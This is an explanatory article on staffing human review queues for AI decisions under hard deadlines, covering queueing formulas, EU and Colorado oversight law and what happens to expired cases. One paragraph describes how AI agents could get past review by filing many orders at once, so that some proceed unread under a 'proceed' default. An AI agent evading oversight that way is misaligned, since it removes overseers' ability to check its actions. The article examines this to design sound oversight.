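# Human review queues for AI decisions under hard time limits

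## What a human review queue is, and where hard time limits come from

A human review queue is the set of decisions by an AI system that are waiting for a person to check them. Banks use these queues for payments that a fraud model has stopped, insurers for claims that software proposes to refuse, online platforms for posts that a classifier has flagged, and software companies for actions that an AI agent has requested permission to take. Reviewers usually have more cases than time, and each case has a point after which checking it no longer helps. Engineers have studied waiting lines for more than a century, and courts and benefits agencies have dealt with overloaded review for decades, so much of what an organisation needs to know about running such a queue is already documented, mostly in work unrelated to AI.

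Take a bank whose fraud model has just held a customer's transfer to a car dealer. Forty held transfers arrive each hour, and five people check them at about six minutes each. If nobody has looked at a transfer after thirty minutes, the bank's software refuses it. (The figures are invented, to fix the terms.)

Each of the five is a *reviewer*, someone who can confirm, change or block an AI decision. The *arrival rate* is forty cases an hour. The *review time*, the time spent working on a case, excluding the wait, is six minutes. Forty cases at six minutes each require 240 minutes of work an hour, and five reviewers have 300 minutes available, so *utilisation*, the share of their working time that arriving cases require, is 80%. The thirty-minute limit is a *hard deadline*, a time after which review can no longer change the outcome or a rule decides the case. The *expiry default* is what the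 rule does with an unreviewed case. It can let the decision proceed, block it, or pass it to someone else.

If a wave of scams pushes arrivals to sixty an hour, utilisation rises to 120%, and ten more cases arrive each hour than the reviewers can finish. After two hours, twenty transfers are waiting ahead of the newest one. The team needs 24 minutes to clear them and six more to review the new case, which uses up the half hour. From then on, about ten transfers an hour expire unreviewed until the surge ends. At 100% utilisation or more, a queue grows without limit unless something removes cases from it, as the deadline does here. This is true even at exactly 100%, because reviewers cannot use the idle minutes of a quiet spell to handle cases that arrive in a later busy one. If the bank aims for a wait of twelve minutes, ten cases can be in line, since the team finishes ten in that time. The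 other ten are its *backlog*.

A manager can limit the damage by choosing which transfers a person reviews and in what order. The rules for that choice are called *triage*. An *escaped error* is a wrong AI decision that takes effect despite these safeguards, such as a scam that the model let through or an honest purchase that the software refused at minute thirty.

### Before the decision, after it, or by sample

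The bank checks decisions before they take effect, when review can still prevent harm. For that reason, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, concentrates on this kind of review as potentially the most consequential. These checks delay honest customers as well as fraudsters.

In other systems, the decision takes effect first and a person reviews it only if someone objects. For example, an applicant refused by a lender's model can ask for human review. The reviewer then confirms the refusal, changes it, or orders the case to be decided again, which is called a *remand*. People who benefit from a mistake don't complain, so appeals are usually *one-sided review*, which can catch only one kind of error. This makes the *reversal rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers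 change, easy to misread. If reviewers change 30 of 100 appealed refusals, the 30% applies only to refusals that someone appealed. The error rate among all the lender's decisions could be far lower or, conceivably, higher.

To learn that error rate, reviewers have to check a random sample of all decisions, including approvals. If they check 400 and find 20 wrong, about 5% of all decisions are wrong, give or take two points. Sampling helps few of the people affected by errors, because most wrong decisions fall outside the sample, and it seldom has a hard deadline. The estimate is also reliable only if reviewers notice the errors in the sample. An organisation can test whether they do with *seeded cases*, which are test cases with known answers mixed in with the real ones in the queue.

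### Where the deadline comes from

The law sets some deadlines. Under the US Take It Down Act, a platform that receives a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the subject's consent has 48 hours to take it down. US federal rules give employer health plans at most 72 hours to decide an urgent claim. Both limits start when the request arrives and cover every later step, so the reviewer gets only the time the other steps leave. If sorting the request, searching for copies and waiting in the queue take 46 of the 48 hours, the reviewer has two hours to decide even a difficult case.

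AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out actions with software tools, create a different sort of limit. A reviewer has to decide before the agent does something irreversible, such as wiring money or deleting a customer database. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes how the software around the model can include approval checkpoints, which restrict what the agent may do on its own. At a checkpoint the agent waits for approval, so a slow review only delays the work. Without one, reviewers have to watch the agent as it runs and step in before the irreversible action, and they may not know when that will come.

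Reid and colleagues also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. One failure they examine is oversight that saturates faster than people can act. They offer an analytical framework and do not count incidents, but the bank's queue makes the worry plausible, since a group of agents can file approval requests much faster than one person can clear them at six minutes each.

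In other settings, the answer loses value over time. Hospitals use software that reads brain scans for signs of a stroke and alerts a specialist, who confirms or dismisses the finding. More brain tissue dies each minute, and the standard window for clot-dissolving drugs closes four and a half hours after symptoms begin. The patient may already have spent much of that time getting to the scanner. A correct reading after the window closes is much less useful. Within the window the loss is gradual, so the hospital has to choose when an unread alert goes to a second doctor.

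A company can often extend a time limit that comes from its own agent by making the agent wait, but it can't extend one set by a statute or by a medical emergency such as a stroke.

### What the law requires of the review

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit or public benefits, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-trusting it, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per person. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products,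 so an organisation planning a queue will need to check the date in the regulation's current text.

The EDPS paper defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In a passage on self-driving cars, it adds that human judgement helps only if the operator has "sufficient time to react" and an interface that supports intervention. The paper does not specify how much time is sufficient, and it expressly offers no legal interpretation.

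Time has a limited legal role in Colorado. The state's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies from 1 January 2027, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending and insurance. A person harmed by such a decision can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, training for the task, and enough information to understand the output. They must also consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The definition does not mention time, and the company owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right arises only after an adverse outcome, so it does not cover favorable decisions.

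Under the rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026, how much time the decision-maker had can affect whether the law covers the tool at all. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter that quotes the adopted text, explains that the rules presume a score or ranking influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or during that decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently analysed substantial other information, had the authority and expertise to do so, and "had the time reasonably necessary". In the rules' own example, a manager who reads work samples and interviews every candidate can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of that review, but one who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot.

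So the time a reviewer spends counts as evidence about the original decision. An employer whose recruiters rush through ranked lists will struggle to rebut the presumption, so an overloaded queue can bring a tool under the law when a well-staffed queue might have kept it outside. For the later review on request, Staney reports that the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish within 45, without help from AI, but reports no similar test of time spent.

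California's rules, which take effect on the same day, have a similar structure. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only to systems that make significant decisions without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This test also has no time requirement, although a person can do little analysis in a few seconds.

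It is uncertain how firmly Colorado will apply any of this. Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Crenshaw also noted that the attorney general had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The National Law Review reported that a federal court stayed enforcement on 27 April 2026 in AI company xAI's challenge to the law's predecessor. According to Staney, enforcement remains on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

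PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules also set out when a company may decline a request for human review. A since-superseded August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), listed factors to weigh in that decision, including the size of the harm, whether anyone could undo it, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. It put the burden of proof on the company. Counting the availability of reviewers is awkward, because a company that hires few of them creates the shortage it can then cite. The draft also required companies to suspend the adverse outcome during review where possible, and to keep timestamps of each review.

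These duties mostly don't apply to the fastest queues. Colorado's statute excludes content moderation and fraud prevention, and the EU Act's list of high-risk uses excludes financial fraud detection. The bank with the thirty-minute limit therefore probably falls outside both laws and has to set its own standard for how much time a reviewer needs.

### The agencies that have faced the problem longest

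Three American institutions have long records of reviewing decisions while overloaded. One is the Social Security Administration, which pays benefits to people who can no longer work because of a disability. State offices make the first decision for it. An applicant who loses can ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then review by the agency's Appeals Council, and can finally go to federal court.

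The immigration courts are part of the Department of Justice. Their judges decide whether the government may deport a person, who is often seeking asylum in the same proceedings, and either side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals. Much of the judges' work is making first decisions rather than reviewing earlier ones, so these courts are a better guide to caseload and delay than to the correction of errors.

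The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who dispute a Department of Veterans Affairs decision on disability pay or other benefits. It can grant the appeal, deny it, or remand the case to the department for more work and a new decision.

All three work over months or years, while the bank has minutes. An agency has time to send for missing medical records, and a claim can usually still be decided after a long delay, but a held transfer can't. Claimants also argue their cases with documents and often a representative, and in immigration court a government lawyer argues the other side. The reviewer of a held transfer typically sees a score and some account data, with nobody there to point out a mistake. Agencies also have little control over how many cases arrive, which depends on recessions, wars and acts of Congress. A bank can shorten its queue by raising the score at which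 its model holds a payment, and a software company can do so by making its agents ask less often, though both then let more decisions through unchecked.

Reviews on request are closer to disability appeals, so the experience of those appeals should carry over fairly directly. Under Colorado's rules, a company has 45 days for each review and cannot control how many rejected applicants will ask for one. The August draft would also have let applicants explain their objection and add evidence. The figures on time and delay need far more caution when applied to a queue of agents waiting for permission to act.

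## How many reviewers a deadline requires

Suppose a company lets AI agents buy supplies but holds every large order until a person approves it. Sixty orders an hour need approval, and each review takes five minutes on average and must start within ten minutes of the order's arrival. The company can work out how many reviewers it needs with a method A. K. Erlang developed in the early 1900s to decide how much capacity the Danish telephone system needed. Call centres and hospitals still use it.

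### The minimum

Write $\lambda$ for the arrival rate, here 60 an hour, and $\mu$ for the number of cases one reviewer can finish in an hour of steady work, here 12. The *offered load* is the arrival rate times the review time:

$$a = \lambda \times \frac{1}{\mu} = 60 \times \frac{1}{12} = 5$$

Every hour brings five hours of work, so the company needs at least five people. With $c$ reviewers, utilisation is $\rho = a/c$.

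*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, states this minimum as a general condition on oversight: the number of outputs times the review time per output must not exceed the available reviewer time. It argues that oversight becomes nominal when an organisation persistently breaks this condition. Five reviewers meet it exactly, but at 100% utilisation their backlog would still keep growing. A sixth reviewer lowers utilisation to 83%, and the queue stabilises.

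How long it settles at is connected to the waiting time by *Little's law*, which J. D. C. Little proved in 1961:

$$L = \lambda W$$

Here $L$ is the average number of cases in some part of the system and $W$ is the average time a case spends there. With 60 cases an hour and a twelfth of an hour for each review, an average of five cases are under review at once, which is again the offered load. A manager can also work out the average wait by counting the cases in the queue. At the same arrival rate, if three cases are waiting on average, the average wait is three minutes. This holds regardless of the order in which reviewers take cases or how irregularly cases arrive, provided the queue isn't growing over the period. But the law gives only the average wait, and whether every case meets a deadline depends on the longest waits.

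### The chance of starting late

The standard *Erlang C* formula gives the chance that a new case will arrive when every reviewer is busy. It applies when cases arrive at random and independently of each other (a *Poisson process*), reviewers take them in order of arrival, and review times follow an exponential distribution. If reviews average five minutes, this distribution implies that about 18% finish within a minute and 5% take more than fifteen.

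An appendix to *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026), a paper on running language models over wireless networks, sets out the derivation. Let $p_n$ be the share of time during which $n$ cases are in the system, either waiting or under review. In a settled queue, the number of cases rises from $n$ to $n+1$ as often as it falls back. It rises at rate $\lambda$. It falls at rate $(n+1)\mu$ while there are enough reviewers for everyone, and at rate $c\mu$ once all of them are busy. It follows that $p_n = p_0\,a^n/n!$ up to $n = c$, and that each further case in the line multiplies the probability by $\rho$. A new case has to wait if it finds $c$ or more cases ahead of it, so adding up those probabilities gives

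$$C = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-\rho}}{\displaystyle\sum_{n=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^n}{n!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-\rho}}$$

For six reviewers and a load of five, the numerator is 130.2 and the sum in the denominator is 91.4, so $C$ is 130.2/(130.2 + 91.4), or 59%.

Most of these waits are short. A busy team finishes $c\mu$ cases an hour, and each extra case in the line is $\rho$ times as likely as one fewer. Together, these two facts make the wait itself exponential for the cases that have to wait, and the chance of waiting longer than a deadline $d$ is

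$$P(W > d) = C\,e^{-(c\mu - \lambda)d}$$

The quantity $c\mu - \lambda$ is the team's spare capacity. Six reviewers can finish 72 orders an hour, 12 more than arrive. Ten minutes is a sixth of an hour, so the exponent is −2. Multiplying 59% by $e^{-2}$ gives 8%, so nearly five orders an hour start late.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Orders that wait at all | Average wait | Orders that start late |
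|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | nearly all, eventually | grows without limit | nearly all, eventually |
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 2.9 minutes | 8% |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 49 seconds | 0.6% |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 17 seconds | 0.04% |
| Two separate teams of 3 | 83% | 70% | 7.0 minutes | 26% |

Late starts fall exponentially as spare capacity grows, so each additional reviewer makes a large difference. A seventh reviewer cuts late starts by a factor of 13, to about one every three hours, and an eighth cuts them to about one every forty hours.

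The company must also specify what the deadline covers. If the reviewer must *decide* within ten minutes and the company sets aside five minutes for the review, an order can wait only five minutes. Six reviewers then miss that limit on 22% of orders and eight miss it on 0.8%, not counting reviews that take longer than five minutes.

There is decent evidence that real queues behave this way. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003), a survey of the research, reproduces data on utilisation and average waits from 3,867 hours at a fairly small call centre, and the pattern closely follows the theory. A held order is like a caller on hold in the respects the formula covers. But callers hang up when they lose patience, which shortens the line for everyone else, while an order stays until someone reviews it or an expiry rule removes it. Erlang C ignores both hang-ups and expiries.

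### Why the average wait is a poor guide

The average wait over all cases is

$$W = \frac{C}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

The textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) gives the average wait as the probability that all reviewers are busy divided by the spare capacity. With six reviewers the average is 2.9 minutes, but some orders still miss the ten-minute limit. While 41% of orders don't wait at all, the other 59% wait five minutes on average, and about one in seven of those waits more than ten. If the agents buy around the clock, the team starts reviewing about 115 orders late every day.

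*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents, applies Erlang C to almost the same case. In its worked example, a manager has 600 seconds to rule on any purchase order of €50,000 or more. The paper counts human review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be undone. A team that fails this test is clearly too small, but a team can be far too small and still pass. Suppose the company lowers its approval threshold a little, so that 67 orders an hour need review instead of 60. With six reviewers, orders would then wait an average of 9.8 minutes, just inside the limit, but reviewers would start 35% of them late. The test should therefore use the share of late cases, which takes one more line of arithmetic. Besanson also argues that nobody should set the rule for escalating cases without looking at the staffing, and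 these numbers support that, since seven extra orders an hour quadrupled the late share.

Utilisation targets have a similar weakness. *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, Green's chapter on hospital capacity, covers 148 maternity units in New York State in 1997. A professional body recommended that such units keep average bed occupancy below 75%. By that measure, 117 units had more beds than they needed and 27 had too few. However, 59 had too few to meet a standard of at most 1% of patients waiting for a bed. The difference comes from small units, which need more slack. A unit needs at least 67 beds to run at 75% occupancy and still meet the 1% standard, and only three of the 148 were that big.

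### One team or several

The last row of the table shows the same effect in the purchasing example. Two teams of three, each taking half of the orders, have the same utilisation as one team of six, but they start 26% of orders late instead of 8%. With separate queues, a reviewer in one team can sit idle while orders wait for the other.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, they recommend slowing the agents, pausing low-priority ones or adding reviewers. This seems to me to be sensible engineering practice only if the maximum depends on the size of the team.

 

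With a ten-minute limit and at most 1% of orders late, three reviewers can handle 17 orders an hour, fewer than six each. Seven reviewers can handle 62, almost nine each. If the smaller team took on as many orders per reviewer as the larger one, more than 1% would be late.

Larger volumes make the gain bigger. Gans and colleagues describe a rule of thumb for large teams, *square-root staffing*:

$$c = a + \beta\sqrt{a}$$

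The margin above the offered load grows only with the square root of the load, and the manager chooses $\beta$ according to how much waiting is acceptable. If the company's agents sent 600 orders an hour, the load would be 50, and Erlang C gives a late share of about 0.1% with 53 reviewers. Ten separate teams of seven would employ 70 people and have a late share of 0.6%. Call centres show the same effect in practice. At one American health insurer with twelve centres, calls took 318 seconds on average, slightly longer than the reviews in the example. Staff were busy 91% of the time, but callers waited only 31 seconds on average, and about 60% didn't wait at all.

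Separate teams may still make sense if reviewers need different expertise or work faster on a queue of their own. *What's in a Queue?* (Kagan, 2026) cites a study by Song and colleagues that found this speedup and attributed it to a stronger feeling of ownership. To match the single team's 8%, the two teams of three would have to cut the average review by 13%, from five minutes to about four minutes and twenty seconds. That may be possible, but the company would want to know whether reviewers would still catch as many errors at that speed.

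### When some reviews take much longer than others

Everything so far assumes exponential review times. Real review times may vary less, as when every order gets the same checklist, or more, as when one order in fifty needs an investigation. The usual measure of this variation is the squared coefficient of variation, $v$, which is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its mean. It is 0 if all reviews take equally long and 1 for the exponential distribution.

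For a single reviewer whose average review takes time $s$, the *Pollaczek–Khinchine formula* gives the exact average wait, whatever the distribution of review times:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+v}{2}\cdot s$$

When a new case arrives, the reviewer is busy with probability $\rho$. The review in progress then has $(1+v)s/2$ left to run on average. This is more than half the average review time if $v$ is above zero, because a case is more likely to arrive during a long review than during a short one. The new case also waits for the cases already in line. By Little's law there are $\lambda W$ of these on average, and each takes $s$ on average, so they add $\rho W$ to the wait. The total is $W = \rho(1+v)s/2 + \rho W$, and solving for $W$ gives the formula.

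If one reviewer is at 80% utilisation and reviews take five minutes on average, the average wait depends on how much review times vary. It is 10 minutes if every review takes exactly five minutes, 20 if review times are exponentially distributed, and 50 if $v = 4$, although the reviewer does the same amount of work in all three cases.

No exact equivalent exists for several reviewers. A common approximation multiplies the Erlang C average wait by $(1+v)/2$, though Gans and colleagues warn that it can be inaccurate for large, busy teams. For the six purchasing reviewers, the approximation gives an average wait of 1.6 minutes if $v$ is 0.1 and 7.3 minutes if $v$ is 4.

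### Errors that come back as work

AI can itself make the work less even. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that either does its tasks by hand or checks drafts produced by AI. Checking a draft takes $r$ hours. Sometimes an error gets past the reviewer and returns to the team as $R$ hours of repair. The human time that an AI-assisted task uses is therefore

$$T_A = r + MR$$

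where $M$ is 1 if an error escapes and 0 if not. Rare but lengthy repairs raise the average of $T_A$ a little and its variance a lot.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task done by hand takes one hour on average, with $v = 0.10$. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses, and repairing it takes an average of about two hours and twenty minutes. With AI, the mean time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while $v$ rises to 1.25. Bartolucci and Vivo apply the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to both versions, for a team that supplies one hour of attention per hour. Below an arrival rate of about 0.76 tasks an hour, tasks wait longer in the AI-assisted queue. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. Above 0.76, the manual team is so near its capacity that the time saved matters more than the added variance. At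 0.9 tasks an hour, the average wait is about 5 hours by hand and 3.1 with AI.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has yet fitted the model to a real team. The model also treats the check and the repair as one uninterrupted block of work, but a faulty order usually comes back days later, and reviewers handle other cases in between. If repairs arrive as separate jobs at random times, the same formula gives a crossing at about 0.52 tasks an hour, so the slowdown still happens but over a narrower range.

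The model also shows when AI can rescue a team that has more work than it can do. Let $\tau_H$ be the mean time per task by hand, $\tau_A$ the mean with AI including repairs, and $K$ the hours of attention the team supplies per hour. AI has to use less human time in total, so $\tau_A < \tau_H$, and the share $x$ of tasks that go through AI has to satisfy

$$x > \frac{\lambda\tau_H - K}{\lambda(\tau_H - \tau_A)}$$

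With the figures above and 1.1 tasks an hour, that share is 61%. Even if the team sends every task through AI, the average wait is almost 14 hours, because utilisation is still about 94%. At 1.2 tasks an hour no share is enough, since checking and repairs alone would take 1.02 hours of work per hour. The AI's drafting speed doesn't affect these results.

The purchasing team should count repairs as part of its workload. Suppose 5% of orders are mistakes that each take the same reviewers an hour to fix later. That adds three hours of work every hour, raising the offered load from five to eight. Eight reviewers, which looked generous in the table, would then be at 100% utilisation. If another department or the supplier fixes the mistakes instead, the review queue runs smoothly but the extra work falls outside it, which is why Bartolucci and Vivo want organisations to follow tasks after handoff.

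### What the formulas leave out

The comparison with telephones is weakest in how cases arrive. Callers and emergency patients mostly act independently, and Green cites several studies in which a Poisson process described unscheduled hospital arrivals well. Agents running on the same model can all react at once to a price change or a software fault. An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman accounts for such bursts by replacing $(1+v)/2$ with $(v_a+v)/2$, where $v_a$ is the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals. If $v_a$ is 4, the six reviewers' average wait rises from 2.9 to 7.3 minutes at the same hourly volume. The company should calculate $v_a$ from its own logs before relying on the table.

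Arrival rates also change predictably over the day. If the agents send 70 orders an hour in the morning and 50 in the afternoon, the average is still 60, but seven reviewers start about 3% of orders late instead of 0.6%, nearly all of them in the morning. Green describes an intensive care unit where admissions ranged from 1.44 on Sundays to 4.40 on Fridays, so a calculation based on the weekly average gave badly wrong estimates of the delays. Call centres therefore calculate the staffing for each half hour separately, then look for a set of shifts that covers all of them.

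The formulas count only reviewers who are at their desks. *Queues with Rechargeable Servers* (2026) adds the number on break, which is the arrival rate times the chance that a break follows a case times the length of the break. If 60 cases arrive an hour and reviewers take fifteen minutes off after every twelve cases, an average of $60 \times \frac{1}{12} \times \frac{1}{4} = 1.25$ people are away, so keeping seven at work takes eight or nine on shift. Gans and colleagues describe a further adjustment for training, meetings and absence. Covering seven desks day and night takes 1,176 hours of work a week. If each employee spends 32 hours of a 40-hour week on cases, the company needs 37 employees.

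Finally, the formulas use a fixed speed for every reviewer, but people's speed varies. In Kagan's online experiments, participants filling virtual grocery orders worked about 20% faster just after a new order came in. But a group that couldn't see the queue did as well overall as one that could, which suggests that people lose the gain in quieter stretches. *Asymmetries of Service* (2024) summarises a study by Kc and Terwiesch of two healthcare settings, where staff got through more patients as the load rose and then fewer when it stayed high. Neither grocery orders nor hospital care is much like judging an AI's decision, so the size of these effects in a review queue is uncertain. Even a small slowdown could matter, though. If tired reviewers need six minutes for an order instead of five, six of them can finish exactly 60 an hour, and the queue starts to grow without limit.

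## What should happen when the deadline passes

Even a well-staffed team starts some reviews too late. With seven reviewers and sixty orders an hour, the purchasing company misses its ten-minute limit about once every three hours, and much more often in a bad hour. Someone has to decide in advance what the software does with those orders, because no reviewer is looking at them when the limit passes.

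### Working back from the last useful moment

The ten-minute limit has been arbitrary so far. Besanson ties such limits to the *reversibility window*, the time in which someone can still undo an action before doing so becomes harder or more expensive. Under the SARC architecture, every rule that brings in a human must include its window.

The company calculates the deadline by subtracting from the window the time needed after a reviewer opens the case. Suppose the agents place orders immediately and the supplier accepts free cancellations for thirty minutes. Cancelling takes five minutes. Reviews take five minutes on average, but about one in twenty takes more than fifteen, so the company allows fifteen. That leaves ten minutes for a case to wait for a reviewer. If the company allowed only five minutes for review, cases could wait twenty minutes, but 37% of the reviews that began at the last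 moment would finish too late to cancel the order.

In the running example, and in Besanson's own procurement case, the software holds the order until someone approves it, so there is nothing to undo. Besanson still calls the manager's 600 seconds a reversibility window, and leaves the figure to the company, its lawyers and the relevant business manager. For a held order, the limit comes from the consequences of delay, such as a quoted price lapsing after half an hour. The subtraction is the same whether review comes before or after the order goes out, but a held order that nobody reviews never goes out, while an order already sent stays in force unless the software cancels it before the window closes. So a company that reviews orders afterwards and has no automatic cancellation has chosen to let unreviewed cases proceed, possibly without realizing it.

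### Proceed or block

Let $p$ be the probability that an unreviewed order is wrong, $H$ the harm if a wrong order goes through, and $B$ the cost of blocking a correct one. Letting the order proceed costs $pH$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)B$. The company should let it proceed only if

$$pH < (1-p)B$$

Suppose 5% of the orders that expire are wrong, and a wrong order does ten times as much harm ($H$) as blocking a correct one ($B$). In units of $B$, the expected harm is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ from proceeding and 0.95 from blocking, so the order should go through. If a wrong order does fifty times as much harm, the expected harm from proceeding rises to 2.5 and the software should block. The two options are equally harmful when $H$ is 19 times $B$. In general, proceeding does less expected harm when the error rate $p$ is below $B/(B+H)$, which is about 9% when $H$ is ten times $B$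 and about 2% when it is fifty times $B$.

Besanson rejects the first option altogether. SARC requires *default-deny*, meaning the software treats an action as denied if nobody can rule on it within its window. Besanson argues that letting cases through when reviewers are unavailable switches off human review under load. That is true of the orders that expire. But at a harm of ten, the company still gains from reviewing the orders it can reach, and blocking the expired ones would cost it nearly twice as much as letting them through.

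A better reason to block is that $p$ is hard to know and easy to underestimate. Even with a sample of 400 decisions, an estimate of 5% could be two points off either way, so the break-even ratio could be anywhere from 13 to 32. Expired orders also aren't typical. Many come from surges, and a software fault that makes agents file too many orders probably also makes more of the orders wrong. If 20% are wrong, the break-even ratio drops to 4, and the company should block even at a harm of ten.

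Agents could also get past review by filing many orders at once. When all seven reviewers are busy, about fourteen simultaneous orders are enough to make the next one wait ten minutes and, if the default is to proceed, go through unread. The agent doesn't have to plan this, since training that rewards completed purchases could favour filing in bulk. If the default is instead to block, anyone who can flood the queue can stop the company's large purchases.

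The company can set different defaults for different orders, letting orders for returnable office supplies proceed and blocking those for custom-built machinery. It also has to decide whose losses to count. When a bank's software refuses an honest transfer at minute thirty, the customer bears most of $B$, so a bank that counts only its own losses will block too often.

### A surge, and what expired cases do to the line

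Suppose a price cut prompts the agents to file 120 orders in one hour, and arrivals then fall back to 60 an hour. Seven reviewers can finish 84 orders an hour. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats arrivals and reviews as steady flows.

During the surge, the line grows by 36 orders an hour. The team finishes 14 orders in ten minutes, so new orders start late once 14 are waiting, which happens after 23 minutes. By the end of the hour, 36 orders are waiting, and the newest will wait almost 26 minutes. After that, the line shrinks by 24 orders an hour, so it takes another 55 minutes for the wait to fall back to ten minutes.

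If reviewers take orders first come, first served, and expired orders keep their place, every order that arrives in between starts late. That is about 128 orders, 73 during the surge and 55 after it. For an hour and a half, the reviewers read only orders that were already decided by default.

If the software removes each order once it has waited ten minutes, the line can't grow past fourteen orders. From minute 23 until the end of the hour, arrivals exceed what the team can finish by 36 orders an hour, so about 22 orders expire. Once arrivals fall back, the line shortens and no more orders expire.

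The surge brought 36 more orders than the team could finish in that hour. Fourteen of them could wait and still be reviewed within the limit, but the other 22 would have been late whatever sequence the team used. In the first version, another 106 orders were late because the team spent time reviewing expired orders. Each of those reviews took five minutes that an order with time left needed, so that order expired too and was then reviewed late.

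| Default for expired orders | Cost per order | If 22 expire | If 128 expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed, harm of 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 64 |
| Proceed, harm of 50 | 2.5 | 55 | 320 |
| Block | 0.95 | 21 | 122 |

The costs are in units of $B$, with 5% of orders wrong. At either level of harm, removing expired orders from the line and using the worse default costs less than leaving them in line and using the better default. The company should therefore start removing expired orders before it debates which default to use.

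Removing expired cases from the queue helps only if expiry closes them. In Besanson's control loop, a manager's refusal sends the agent back to plan something else, while a timeout ends the run. If agents refiled their expired orders instead, the queue would be as long as if nobody had removed anything. When a late review is still useful, for example because a bad order can be cancelled for a fee, the company can put expired cases on a separate list to review during quiet periods. After this surge, the team would have enough spare time to clear the queue and all 22 expired orders in about an hour and a half.

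*Extending* the deadline would also have worked here. With a limit of 26 minutes instead of ten, every order would have started in time, provided the supplier kept its price open that long. Extension suits a temporary surge. If 120 orders an hour became normal, the wait would eventually reach any new limit, and orders would then expire at the same rate as before.

*Passing cases upward* needs spare capacity at the next level. During the surge, the software would send senior staff 36 expired orders an hour, which at five minutes each is full-time work for three people. A company with a single purchasing director would only move the overload to a higher-paid employee. Even a senior reviewer who never makes a mistake saves at most what the better default would have cost, which is 0.5 per order at a harm of ten and 0.95 at fifty. If the director's time and the extra delay cost more than that,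 the company should apply the default. An unread stroke alert at a hospital is different. Either default can do grave harm, by ignoring a true alarm or treating a false one, so a second doctor's review is worth a great deal.

### When people hurry to beat the deadline

A deadline can also affect the cases that reviewers do reach, if they rush to finish in time. Most of the evidence comes from drug regulators and courts.

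Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In 2008 the agency aimed to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. An application that passes its deadline stays undecided, so the deadline puts pressure only on the agency.

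That year Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. They counted drugs that the FDA withdrew or gave a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. Their original figures were 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the rest, but the FDA found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of the other 226. Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black box warnings and said the FDA had missed many itself.

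The percentages amount to about 13 drugs against 11, so a few corrections can change them a lot. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) did a larger analysis and again found that approvals clustered before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed its safety results in *Time Enough for Safety*, writing that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting both problems, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. Nardinelli was an economist at the agency whose decisions were in question, which is a reason for care but doesn't make the corrections wrong.

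The rush before deadlines is well established, but these data don't establish that it causes harm. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at month-ends and before national holidays, when no formal deadline applies, and that drugs approved in those surges have more adverse effects, including deaths. This is still a correlation, but it supports the claim of harm without relying on the disputed American deadline data, and it is strongest for the drugs that regulators rushed most.

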